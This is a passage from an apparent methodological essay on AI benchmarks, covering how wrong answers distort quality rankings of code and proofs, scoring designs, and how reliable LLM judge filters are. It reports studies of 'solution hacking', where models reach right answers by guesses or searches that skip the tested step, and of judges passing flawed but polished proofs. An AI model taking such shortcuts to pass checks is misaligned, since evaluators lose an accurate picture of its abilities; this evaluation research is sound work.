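Many studies of code quality exclude failures, so they don't show how much wrong answers would change the ranking. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) compare quality only on tasks that every compared model solved. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) includes only changes to existing software that passed the benchmark's tests.

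The closest test comes from Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for the competition-style problems in LiveCodeBench, using tools that examine a program without running it. One tool, Pylint, flags style violations, needlessly complex structure and likely mistakes. The researchers report average scores for the best model from each of ten organizations, first over all its programs and then over only those that passed.

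On hard tasks, excluding failing programs hardly changes how the ten models rank by average number of Pylint findings per program. The rankings with and without those programs have a rank correlation of 0.96. For seven of the ten models, the average falls when failures are excluded, so their failing programs had made them look worse.

Mistral-Large is the clearest case of a model that looks better when its failures are included. On hard tasks, it averages 7.96 findings over all its programs, the fewest of the ten models. Over its passing programs alone, it averages 10.23 and drops to second place behind OpenAI's o3. This is mostly because its failing programs are shorter, which leaves less code in which to find problems. Its programs average 26 lines of code with failures included and 32 without, while the number of findings per 100 lines barely changes, from about 31 to 32.

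Across all the programs, failing code is also shorter on average than passing code and has fewer comments, but it scores worse on maintainability, which is how easily a programmer could understand and change it. A metric that favors shorter code would therefore tend to rank failing programs above passing ones in this collection, while a maintainability metric would tend to do the opposite.

This test is weaker than ProofRank's. Each model passes a different set of tasks, so excluding failures also changes which tasks count, probably in favor of easier ones. Huang and colleagues warn that averages for the less accurate models are unstable because those models have few passing programs on hard tasks. The test also covers only the most accurate model from each of ten organizations, whereas the largest gains in ProofRank went to models that fail about two thirds of the problems.

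*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 programming languages and scored the structure of their code from 0 to 1. Stable-Code-Instruct-3B got the best structure score, 0.588, but its average correctness was 0.7%, so nearly all the code behind that score didn't work. Yi-Coder-9B, the most accurate model at 23.6%, scored 0.519 for structure.

Arefin doesn't report the same score for passing programs alone, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Among the other eight models, the more accurate ones tend to score higher on structural quality, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between correctness and structural quality. Including Stable-Code lowers the correlation to 0.07.

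Other results suggest that the direction depends on the model and the metric. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) compared failing and passing programs on 53 complexity measures. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to write more complex code when they failed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to write simpler code.

Even a single wrong program can look simpler than a correct one on one measure and more complex on another. When asked for the even digits between two numbers, GPT-4o wrote a program that returned all the even numbers between them. The program was shorter than a correct version, but it scored 94.9 on Halstead effort, a complexity measure calculated from a program's operators and operands, while the correct version scored 48.6.

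*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a correlation of only 0.075 between correctness and structural quality in C# tasks. If that held for every model, failing programs would on average score about as well as passing ones, and including the failing ones would barely change a quality ranking.

None of these code studies used an LLM judge to score quality. *The effort halo*, by Faros AI, a company that sells comparisons of AI coding tools, audits an LLM judge that scores a proposed code change against a list of the task's requirements without running the code. Its score is therefore meant to measure correctness, not a separate quality. Among changes that passed none of a task's tests, the highest average score for any model was 0.86. That model had solved 16% of the tasks, and a model that had solved 33% scored lower on its failed changes.

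Across all failed changes, though, Faros AI found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a model's average score and its true ability. Stronger models usually failed with code that was closer to working, and the judge scored that code higher. Including failures would therefore mostly help stronger models on this kind of score, whereas in ProofRank it mostly helped weaker ones.

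## What are the ways to take correctness into account?

Researchers can take correctness into account in several ways, and the choice can change which model ranks higher on the same answers. Suppose two models attempt ten problems, four easy and six hard. The strong model solves all four easy problems, each with a quality of 0.80, and five of the hard ones, each with a quality of 0.50. The weak model solves only the four easy problems, each with a quality of 0.70. Every wrong answer scores 0.90 for quality because it leaves out the difficult part.

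The strong model solves more problems and also writes the better answer wherever both succeed. It still loses under two of the designs below.

### Three averages

The simplest design averages quality over all answers, whether correct or wrong, which gives the earlier formula $\bar{Q} = aQ_c + (1 - a)Q_w$. Here $a$ is accuracy, and $Q_c$ and $Q_w$ are the mean quality of correct and wrong answers.

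The strong model scores 0.66 and the weak model scores 0.82, but 0.54 of the weak model's score comes from its six wrong answers. This average measures how good the answers look to a reader who never checks them. It might be useful for studying how easily wrong answers mislead people, but it is a poor guide to which model writes better solutions.

An own-solved score is $Q_c$ alone, the average over the problems that the model solved. It measures how good a model's answers tend to be when they are right, which might be useful to a programmer who tests every program and throws away the failures. In the example, the strong model scores 5.7/9, or 0.63, and the weak model scores 0.70. Wrong answers no longer count, but the weak model still scores higher because its average covers only easy problems, while the strong model's includes five hard ones.

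Scoring each model only on the problems it solved can favor models that solve very few, as happened in *EFFIBENCH*, a benchmark of program speed. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024) gave 42 models 1,000 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They measured the running time of each passing program as a multiple of that of a fast human-written solution. StarCoder2-15B had the best average, 2.59 times the human solution, but it had solved only seven problems. The models in second and third place had solved four and eleven. GPT-4 solved 508 and averaged 3.12. Huang, Qing and colleagues explain that models with low accuracy solve only fairly simple problems, for which efficient code is easier to write.

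A zero-for-failure score keeps every problem in the average but counts each wrong answer as zero. Setting $Q_w$ to zero in the formula above leaves

$$Q_0 = aQ_c$$

This is the quality a user gets per problem posed, if a failed answer is worth nothing. The strong model scores 0.57 and the weak model 0.28.

The same product appears in Kayser and colleagues (2021), *e-ViL*, a benchmark for models that answer a question about an image and then explain their answer in a sentence. Human annotators judged whether each explanation of a correct answer justified it. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as two thirds, a "weak no" as one third and a "no" as 0. The average of these judgments, $S_E$, is an own-solved score. Kayser and colleagues multiplied it by $S_T$, the model's score on the questions themselves, which is accuracy in most cases:

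$$S_O = S_T \times S_E$$

They wanted to avoid favoring models that produce a few good explanations but neglect the task. On VQA-X, one of their three datasets, the model RVT explained its correct answers better than the model PJ-X, with an $S_E$ of 67.1 against 65.4. But RVT scored only 68.6 on the questions, against 76.4 for PJ-X, so its overall score, $S_O$, was lower, at 46.0 against 49.9. Of the four models, RVT ranked second on $S_E$ and last on $S_O$.

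The product also counts every explanation of a wrong answer as worthless, which Kayser and colleagues call a simplification. An explanation can describe the image accurately even when the answer it supports is wrong.

### Comparing models on the same problems

A shared-solved comparison uses only the problems that both models solved. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of problems that models A and B solved, and $q_{A,i}$ is the quality of A's answer to problem $i$, the difference between them is

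$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{|S_A \cap S_B|} \sum_{i \in S_A \cap S_B} (q_{A,i} - q_{B,i})$$

This comparison shows which model writes better answers to problems that both can solve. In the example, both models solve the four easy problems, and the strong model scores higher on them, 0.80 to 0.70.

*Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares models this way and criticizes EFFIBENCH for scoring different models on different sets of tasks. Its benchmark has 121 programming tasks. A correct program's score is roughly the percentage of other correct programs in a collection that it matches or beats in efficiency.

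They asked whether larger models write faster code. Larger models usually solve more problems, so scoring each model on all the problems it solved would have mixed the effect of size with the effect of solving harder problems. On problems that the compared models all solved, the larger model of the same family was more efficient in seven of twelve pairs and less efficient by more than 1% in four.

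In a shared-solved comparison, a model has no single score because the set of problems changes with each opponent. If each pair among models A, B and C shares a different solved problem, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. ProofRank combines such results into one ranking by fitting Bradley-Terry ratings, but these ratings are a compromise between comparisons on different problems.

The extra work of computing ratings doesn't always change the results much. Petrov and colleagues also published each model's average shortening ratio and average diversity. The rank correlation between these averages and the corresponding ratings is 0.95 for conciseness (with the sign reversed, because a lower ratio is better) and 0.96 for diversity. Outliers cause one of the few differences. Grok-4.1-Fast sometimes writes out its entire solution twice, which raises its average ratio a lot, but in a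 pairwise comparison a very wordy proof loses no more than a slightly wordy one.

A stricter design keeps only the problems that every model solved, so every model is scored on the same set. With two models, this is the same as a shared-solved comparison. With more models, the set shrinks, and it can't be larger than the number of problems the least accurate model solved. In EFFIBENCH, for example, one model solved four problems, so a set solved by all 42 models could contain at most four.

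Huang, Qing and colleagues therefore used this design only for their seven closed models, which had 210 solved problems in common. It changed one of their findings. When each model was scored on all the problems it had solved, GPT-3.5-turbo's code seemed to have become slower between the first version and the November 2023 version, going from 3.18 to 3.40 times the human solution's running time, and the later version ranked last of the seven. On the 210 common problems, the later version's code was slightly faster than the first version's, at 3.07 against 3.10, and it ranked third.

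Much of the apparent slowdown probably came from a few extreme programs. The later version's slowest passing program took 68.7 times as long as the human solution, but its slowest on the common problems took only 6.1 times as long. Liu and colleagues warn about averaging ratios because extreme values can distort the result. If model A is half as fast as model B on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one, its average speedup over B is 1.495, which wrongly suggests that A is generally faster.

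*Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to write faster code and compared the trained and untrained versions of each model. It used only problems for which every version had at least one working program among 100 attempts, because it considers the running time of a failed program undefined and so has nothing to average.

Even with 100 attempts, many problems dropped out. For the smallest model, StarCoder-1B, 40.6% of the problems in one collection remained and 30.5% in another. For the largest, CodeLlama-13B, the shares were 60.4% and 79.3%.

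Kayser and colleagues decided against using only the questions that every model had answered correctly. A later model might fail some of those questions, so other researchers could not reuse the benchmark. The set would also lean toward questions that the weakest model can answer. Instead, the team shuffled the test questions once and, for each model, took the first 300 it had answered correctly, so that the samples overlapped as much as possible.

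The ten-problem example shows how both objections can matter. Suppose the strong model's qualities on the four easy problems are 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65, which still average 0.80. A third model is then added to the benchmark and solves only the last two of these problems. On the problems that all three solved, the strong model averages 0.65 and the weak model 0.70, so the weak model takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. In a shared-solved comparison, the third model would have no direct effect on the result between the first two.

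### Letting a correct answer always win

Another design compares pairs of answers on all the problems, but a correct answer always beats a wrong one. If both answers are correct, the higher-quality one wins, and if both are wrong, they tie. This matches the preferences of a user who puts correctness first and considers quality only when both answers are correct.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the accuracies of models A and B, $s$ the share of problems that both solve, and $q$ the share of those on which A's answer is better. Then

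$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2} + s\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second term rewards accuracy and the third rewards quality. In the example, $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.4, $s$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 1, so the strong model wins 95% of the comparisons. With no rule it would win 45%, because the weak model's wrong answers would beat its answers on five hard problems.

The formula also limits how far quality can make up for lower accuracy. The third term can lower A's win rate by at most $s/2$, and $s$ cannot exceed $b$. A model that solves at least twice as many problems as its opponent therefore cannot lose under this rule, however much better the opponent's correct answers are.

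### Adjusting for style

The last design changes the statistical model instead of the set of answers. ProofRank's ratings already include a small adjustment of this kind, the term $\gamma$ for the advantage of coming first in the prompt. A benchmark could add a similar term for a stylistic feature such as length. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the lengths of the two answers in hundreds of words, the Bradley-Terry formula would use $\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma + \delta(x_a - x_b)$ instead of $\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma$.

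The fit estimates $\delta$ and the ratings together from the verdicts. If $\delta$ is −0.4 and position gives no advantage, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is 200 words shorter wins 69% of the time. The extra wins due to length don't raise its rating. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

A length term only partly deals with wrong answers. It removes the advantage of wrong answers that win because they are short, but it does the same to correct answers that are short because they are well written. For a conciseness metric, it would remove most of what the metric is supposed to measure. Wrong answers that win for some other reason, such as having only one idea, keep their advantage.

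A term for correctness itself would be more direct. Let $x$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that $\delta$ measures how much correctness helps or hurts an answer with the judge. In the example, the ratings would then depend only on the five problems where both models are right or both are wrong. The strong model wins four of these and ties one.

However, using a single $\delta$ for many models means assuming that wrong answers get the same bonus whichever model writes them. The ProofRank results contradict this. Step-3.5-Flash gained mostly from proofs with a wrong result, while Gemini-3-Flash gained mostly from incomplete proofs with the right result. Leaving out wrong answers doesn't require this assumption.

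### When the weak model improves

The designs also differ in how they respond to a real improvement in quality. Suppose the quality score of the weak model's four correct answers rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and nothing else changes. The weak model now writes the better answer on every problem both models solve.

| Design | Strong model, before | Weak model, before | Strong model, after | Weak model, after |
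|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Own-solved score | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Shared-solved comparison | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Zero-for-failure score | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Correct always beats wrong | 95% | 5% | 55% | 45% |

Only the shared-solved comparison changes its winner when the weak model's correct answers go from worse than the other model's to better. The first two designs put the weak model ahead in both cases, and the last two put it behind in both. Its zero-for-failure score could be at most 0.40, even if all its correct answers were perfect.

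Keeping the strong model ahead is reasonable for someone who will ask each model all ten problems and wants to know which is more useful overall, since it solves nine of them. But the shared-solved comparison is the only one in the table that gives the right winner both times for the narrower question of which model writes better correct answers.

### Several designs on one benchmark

Real models can differ in the same way. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,000 data-science tasks adapted from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The tasks require Python libraries that often offer a fast and a slow way to get the same result. For example, computing a running maximum within each group of a table takes about ten times as long if the program calls a small Python function for every group instead of using the library's built-in method.

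For each task, the researchers pooled the correct programs from all 16 models with a human-written one. If $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the running times of the fastest and slowest programs in the pool, a correct program with running time $t$ scores

$$B = \frac{\log t_{\max} - \log t}{\log t_{\max} - \log t_{\min}}$$

The fastest program scores 1 and the slowest scores 0. In a typical task, the slowest takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and a program that takes twice as long as the fastest scores 0.74.

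Gong and colleagues report the share of tasks each model solved, its average $B$ with failures counted as zero, and its average $B$ on only the tasks it solved. For six of the models, they also report the average $B$ on the 131 tasks that all six solved. The table gives all four measures as percentages.

| Model | Solved | Zero-for-failure | Own-solved | Solved by all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9 | 48.0 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
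| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 61.3 | 42.4 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.7 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.5 | 28.7 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 43.0 | 23.5 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2 | 29.6 | 73.6 | 76.7 |

GPT-5.4 is far ahead of Kimi-K2.5 on the zero-for-failure score, but Kimi-K2.5 has the best own-solved score of all 16 models. The EFFIBENCH results are a reason to be suspicious of that top score, since Kimi-K2.5 solves the fewest tasks of the six and might have solved mostly those where fast code is easy to write.

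On the 131 common tasks, Kimi-K2.5 stays in front, and its lead over GPT-5.4 grows from 1.9 points to 3.2. That lead is still small, equivalent to Kimi-K2.5 having the fastest program in the pool and GPT-5.4 the slowest on about four tasks.

Gong and colleagues also compared models in pairs, using only the tasks that both had solved. A model wins a task if its program is at least 10% faster than its opponent's. Averaged over its five opponents, GPT-5.4 wins 42.9% of tasks and loses 25.2%, while Kimi-K2.5 wins 39.5% and loses 23.1%. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.4 scores 58.9% and Kimi-K2.5 58.2%. Across all 16 models the gap is smaller, 61.1% to 60.7%.

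Kimi-K2.5 still leads GPT-5.4 on average speed score, but not on wins. The two measures can differ because a win counts the same whether a program is 10% faster or a hundred times faster, and because each pair of models has its own set of common tasks. Gong and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2.5's high score reflects real efficiency and not a favorable mix of tasks. The evidence supports ranking Kimi-K2.5 at the top with GPT-5.4, but it doesn't establish which of the two writes faster code.

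DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the difference between accuracy and speed more clearly. It solves 175 more tasks than Kimi-K2.5, but it loses 33.5% of its comparisons against its five opponents and wins only 30.0%.

Own-solved scores are less trustworthy when a model has solved only a few tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has the lowest own-solved score of all 16 models, 42.6, but the highest on the 68 tasks that use the PyTorch library, 84.2. It solved 19 of those tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 44 of them and scored 53.6, and the human-written programs scored 78.7.

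### How zero-for-failure scores repeat accuracy

A zero-for-failure score is accuracy multiplied by quality, so its ranking mostly follows whichever of the two varies more between models. In DSEffi-Bench, the most accurate model solves 3.9 times as many tasks as the least accurate, while the highest own-solved score is only 1.7 times the lowest. The zero-for-failure ranking is therefore almost the same as the accuracy ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

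Quality is also correlated with accuracy in this benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and the own-solved score is 0.78, or 0.93 without Kimi-K2.5. Much of the partial decoupling of correctness and efficiency that Gong and colleagues describe comes from that one model.

Another of their experiments shows how little a zero-for-failure score rises when a model's correct answers improve. They had Kimi-K2.5 revise its correct programs, using measurements of where each program spent its time and a guide to common causes of slow code. Its own-solved score rose from 73.6 to 88.3, above the human-written programs' 86.6, while the share of tasks it solved fell slightly, from 40.2% to 39.3%. Its zero-for-failure score rose only from 29.6 to 34.7, which would move it from eighth place to seventh if the other models' scores stayed the same.

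ProofRank's adaptivity metric, which measures whether a model can solve a problem with a required technique, shows the same tendency. A model wins a comparison only if it succeeds and its opponent fails. If both succeed or both fail, they tie. The ratings therefore don't measure the quality of successful proofs and rank the models exactly as their success rates do. Petrov and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between adaptivity and accuracy, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the other four metrics. Without GPT-OSS-120B, which the choice of techniques put at a disadvantage, the correlation would be 0.95.

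Some of this is unavoidable, because following a required technique to a correct proof takes mathematical ability. Conciseness gives a cleaner test. Dividing 1 by a model's average shortening ratio roughly measures how much of its text is necessary, and the results range from 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.28 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy is 0.36. Multiplying the measure by accuracy, which amounts to scoring failures as zero, raises the correlation to 0.91. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the wordiest of the 13 models, then ranks ninth, ahead of the far more concise Step-3.5-Flash.

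A zero-for-failure score also depends on where the quality scale starts. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.9 and a quality of 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. The second wins, by 0.30 to 0.27. If the same quality scale ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the first would win, by 1.17 to 0.80. Own-solved scores and shared-solved comparisons keep the same winner after this shift.

In DSEffi-Bench, the slowest correct program gets the same zero as a program that crashes, although most users would much prefer the slow one. On ProofRank's shortening ratio, where lower is better, a zero for failure would be the best possible score. Researchers can avoid choosing a quality score for failures by publishing accuracy and quality as separate numbers, much as Wu and Aji proposed separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language.

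## How good must the correctness check be?

A correctness check keeps wrong answers out of the quality comparison only if it catches them. Any wrong answer it accepts, called a false positive, is scored for quality as if it were right.

### ProofRank's two checks

ProofRank uses GPT-OSS-120B to filter solutions in two steps. The model first compares the solution's final answer with the known one. It then checks that the argument is complete, meaning that every step follows from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact.

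Petrov and colleagues tested this filter on 200 randomly chosen solutions, with GPT-5.4 as the reference judge. The answer check alone agreed with GPT-5.4 on 73% of them, the completeness check alone on 88%, and the two together on 91.5%. The researchers settled the 17 remaining disagreements by hand. GPT-5.4 was right in 13 cases and the filter in four, so they put the filter's accuracy at 93.5%.

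The filter made 13 errors, accepting ten wrong solutions and rejecting three correct ones. All ten wrong solutions left out an important step, although most followed an approach that could plausibly have worked. Leaving out a step tends to make a wrong proof look short and simple, so these errors are the most likely to affect a quality score.

The true accuracy may be lower than 93.5%, because nobody checked the 183 solutions on which the filter and GPT-5.4 agreed. A wrong proof that both accepted counts as a success for the filter. Human graders make mistakes too. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants judged 5,062 proofs by AI models. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, which gives an error rate of about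 5% per judge.

Cost was one reason to use a weaker model as the filter. Checking the whole benchmark with GPT-5.4 would have cost about $4,800, or over $12,000 with all the additional experiments. GPT-OSS-120B did the same work in under an hour on hardware the authors already had.

But an inexpensive judge wasn't good enough for problems that ask only for a proof. Petrov and colleagues tried GPT-OSS-120B and two other low-cost models, and found them either too inaccurate or biased toward certain models' proofs. That bias would carry over into the ratings. When the final answer is known, by contrast, the filter can reject every solution with a wrong result, however convincing the argument looks.

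One of the rejected judges was OPC-R1-8B, a small model that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained to grade proofs. On their own test set it was right 83.8% of the time, or 88.1% by majority vote over five readings. On ProofRank's 200 solutions it was right only 71.5% of the time. Petrov and colleagues think this is because the problems are harder and the models stronger, which makes the wrong solutions more convincing. The original test set also resembled the grader's training data, which probably raised the earlier score. A filter validated on older proofs may therefore not be accurate enough for newer ones.

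Checking only the final answer isn't enough either. Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade the proofs that came with correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had found about as many correct answers, lost only about 8%.

Another reason for caution about GPT-OSS-120B is that it is both the filter and one of the 13 models it filters. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than any other model's. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of each other model's.

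### How many wrong answers remain

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the filter accepts, and $s$ the share of its correct answers that the filter accepts. Out of all the model's answers, a share $sa$ is correct and accepted, and a share $f(1-a)$ is wrong and accepted. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is therefore

$$c = \frac{f(1-a)}{f(1-a) + sa}$$

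Petrov and colleagues don't report how many of their 200 solutions were wrong, but we can estimate it. The filter accepts 54% of the 13 models' solutions on average, so a random sample should contain about 108 accepted solutions and 92 rejected ones. Correcting for the ten false positives and the three wrongly rejected solutions gives about 101 correct and 99 wrong. That makes $f$ about 10% and $s$ about 97%. Because the estimate of $f$ is based on only ten false positives, the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

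Suppose the check accepts $f = 10\%$ of wrong answers and $s = 95\%$ of correct ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are then wrong for a model with 90% accuracy, compared with about 20% for a model with 30% accuracy. The share is higher for the weaker model because it produces more wrong answers that the check could accept and fewer correct ones.

How good the filter must be depends on how often the model is right. If we want at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, the filter could let through 45% of the wrong answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, but only about 2% of those from a model that is right 30% of the time.

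Wrong answers that pass the filter can still affect ratings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a correct answer loses 70% of its comparisons with a wrong one and the two models are otherwise equally good. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the shares of wrong answers among the accepted answers of the accurate and the weak model. If the filter's errors on one model's answers are independent of its errors on the other's, the accurate model wins a share $\frac{1}{2} - 0.2(c_B - c_A)$ of comparisons.

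| Wrong answers that the filter accepts | Wrong among accepted, 90% model | Wrong among accepted, 30% model | Undeserved lead of the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 10% | 70% | 196 points |
| 50% | 6% | 55% | 161 points |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | 60 points |
| 3.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 24 points |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2% | 7 points |

The 50% row roughly matches what an answer check alone would allow. The check's result differed from GPT-5.4's on 54 of the 200 solutions, and most of those solutions presumably had right answers but incomplete arguments. In this example, an answer check removes less than a fifth of the distortion, which fits the earlier finding that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss remained when only the final answer had to be right.

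A filter that accepts 10% of wrong answers removes about 70% of the distortion. The remaining 60 points hardly matter for conciseness, where the models are spread over 1,800 points, but they are a quarter of the range for cognitive simplicity. Reducing the distortion to 24 points, the smallest margin of error on any of these ratings, would require a filter that accepts only 3.5% of wrong answers.

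The rate $f$ probably also differs between models. If the filter accepted 10% of every model's wrong answers, a model that solved nothing would still score 10%. Qwen3-8B, one of the two weak baselines, has a measured accuracy of 8.1%. The margin of error is 2.7 points, but the figure suggests that the filter accepts a smaller share of this model's wrong answers, perhaps because more of them end in a false result.

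### Does polish help a wrong answer pass?

So far we have assumed that the wrong answers that pass the check are typical of all wrong answers. If polished ones pass more often, the check helps less than we would expect from its error rate.

Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are polished and beat a correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and beat it 50% of the time. The average is again 70%. Suppose also that the filter accepts 15% of the polished answers and 5% of the clumsy ones. It still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, but three quarters of those it accepts are polished, so the accepted wrong answers beat a correct answer 80% of the time. The weak model's undeserved lead grows from 60 points to about 90.

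There is some evidence that presentation misleads judges when they grade proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more was a pass. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs they failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. A judge can pass many proofs that experts failed and still look well calibrated. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because it also failed 12.3% of the proofs they had passed, which partly offset the ones it wrongly passed.

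Gonzalez and colleagues also measured the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, in each proof. Density correlated with the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (+0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (+0.157), an effect they call "proof by intimidation". For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.036, not distinguishable from zero.

I'd not put much weight on these two correlations.

Each accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and Gonzalez and colleagues compared density with the judge's score without adjusting for the experts' scores. Dense proofs might simply be better, although GPT-5.2 Pro, whose average scores were the closest to the experts', didn't give them higher scores. A proof full of formulas would also tend to do worse on computational ease, so polish that helps a wrong proof pass a judge doesn't always help it in a quality comparison. ProofRank's ten false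 positives are more direct evidence, because leaving out a step can help a proof both pass the judge and win the comparison.

In some runs the judges wrote an analysis along with the grade. They often described a serious flaw but passed the proof anyway, much like GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's study. More detailed instructions didn't help GPT-5.2 Pro either. Its correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69 with the standard grading scheme and 0.67 with a stricter one.

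### Proofs that are hard to judge

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on 888 proofs from undergraduate and doctoral mathematics that experts had also graded. The model accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs, but also 61.3% of the invalid ones. The last two columns of the table show the results of putting each judge's rates into the formula for $c$.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Wrong among accepted, 90% model | Wrong among accepted, 30% model |
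|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 4% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 6% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 7% | 60% |

These rates are too pessimistic for ProofRank. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which an AI judge's repeated verdicts disagreed, and discarded those that were easy to judge. Their proofs also use more advanced mathematics than ProofRank's, and had no known final answer that could be used to catch false results. In ProofRank's validation, GPT-OSS-120B seems to have missed only about one in five of the incomplete proofs with a right final answer. If it missed 61% of them, about 30% of all wrong answers would pass, and 43% of the accepted answers from a model with 30% accuracy would be wrong.

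Switching to a stronger judge can introduce a different error. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. In the formula, a lower $s$ raises the share of wrong answers only slightly, from 20% to 23% for the weaker model when $f$ is 10% and $s$ falls from 95% to 79%. But a judge that rejects proofs for conventional omissions will reject some good proofs because they are concise, which would also distort a conciseness metric.

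Another fix is to run the judge several times. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on experts' annotations and accepted a proof only if the judge accepted it in all eight runs. On 94 held-out proofs, this lowered the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight runs had erred independently, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed. The judge evidently accepts many of the same invalid proofs repeatedly, so running it more times can't replace a better judge.

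*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses a milder rule. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads each proof four times alongside a correct reference proof, and at least three of the four verdicts must be favorable. The reference proof may help less than expected. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges the official solution, the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

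### Right results from invalid steps

A correct final answer can come from a step that makes no sense. In an example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model has to multiply the number of an animal's organs by the number of cells in each. It uses the cell count of a different organ, but the number of organs is zero, so the product is still correct.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models reach a right answer by what they call solution hacking, which is replacing the step a problem is meant to test with a guess, a numerical search or a formula recalled from memory. They had 11 models write 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three AI judges checked the solutions for shortcuts.

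The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Among answers that counted as correct, it flagged between 8.2% (Gemini-3.1-Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1). As the formula predicts, the correct-looking answers of GPT-4.1, the least accurate model, were the least trustworthy.

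The exact shares are doubtful, though. Ren and colleagues compared the panel with experts and found that it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They treat their figures as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But at those error rates, the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share is below about 30%. The low figure for textbook problems shows that false alarms are rarer there, so for most models it is unclear whether the figures are too high or too low.

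A shortcut can also produce a correct answer. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tries primes near it until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct, and ProofRank's filter should accept it.

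The number of false positives depends on which reasoning errors a benchmark allows. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an abandoned attempt or the model later repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Benchmark designers should therefore state which errors they allow before they report a filter's accuracy.

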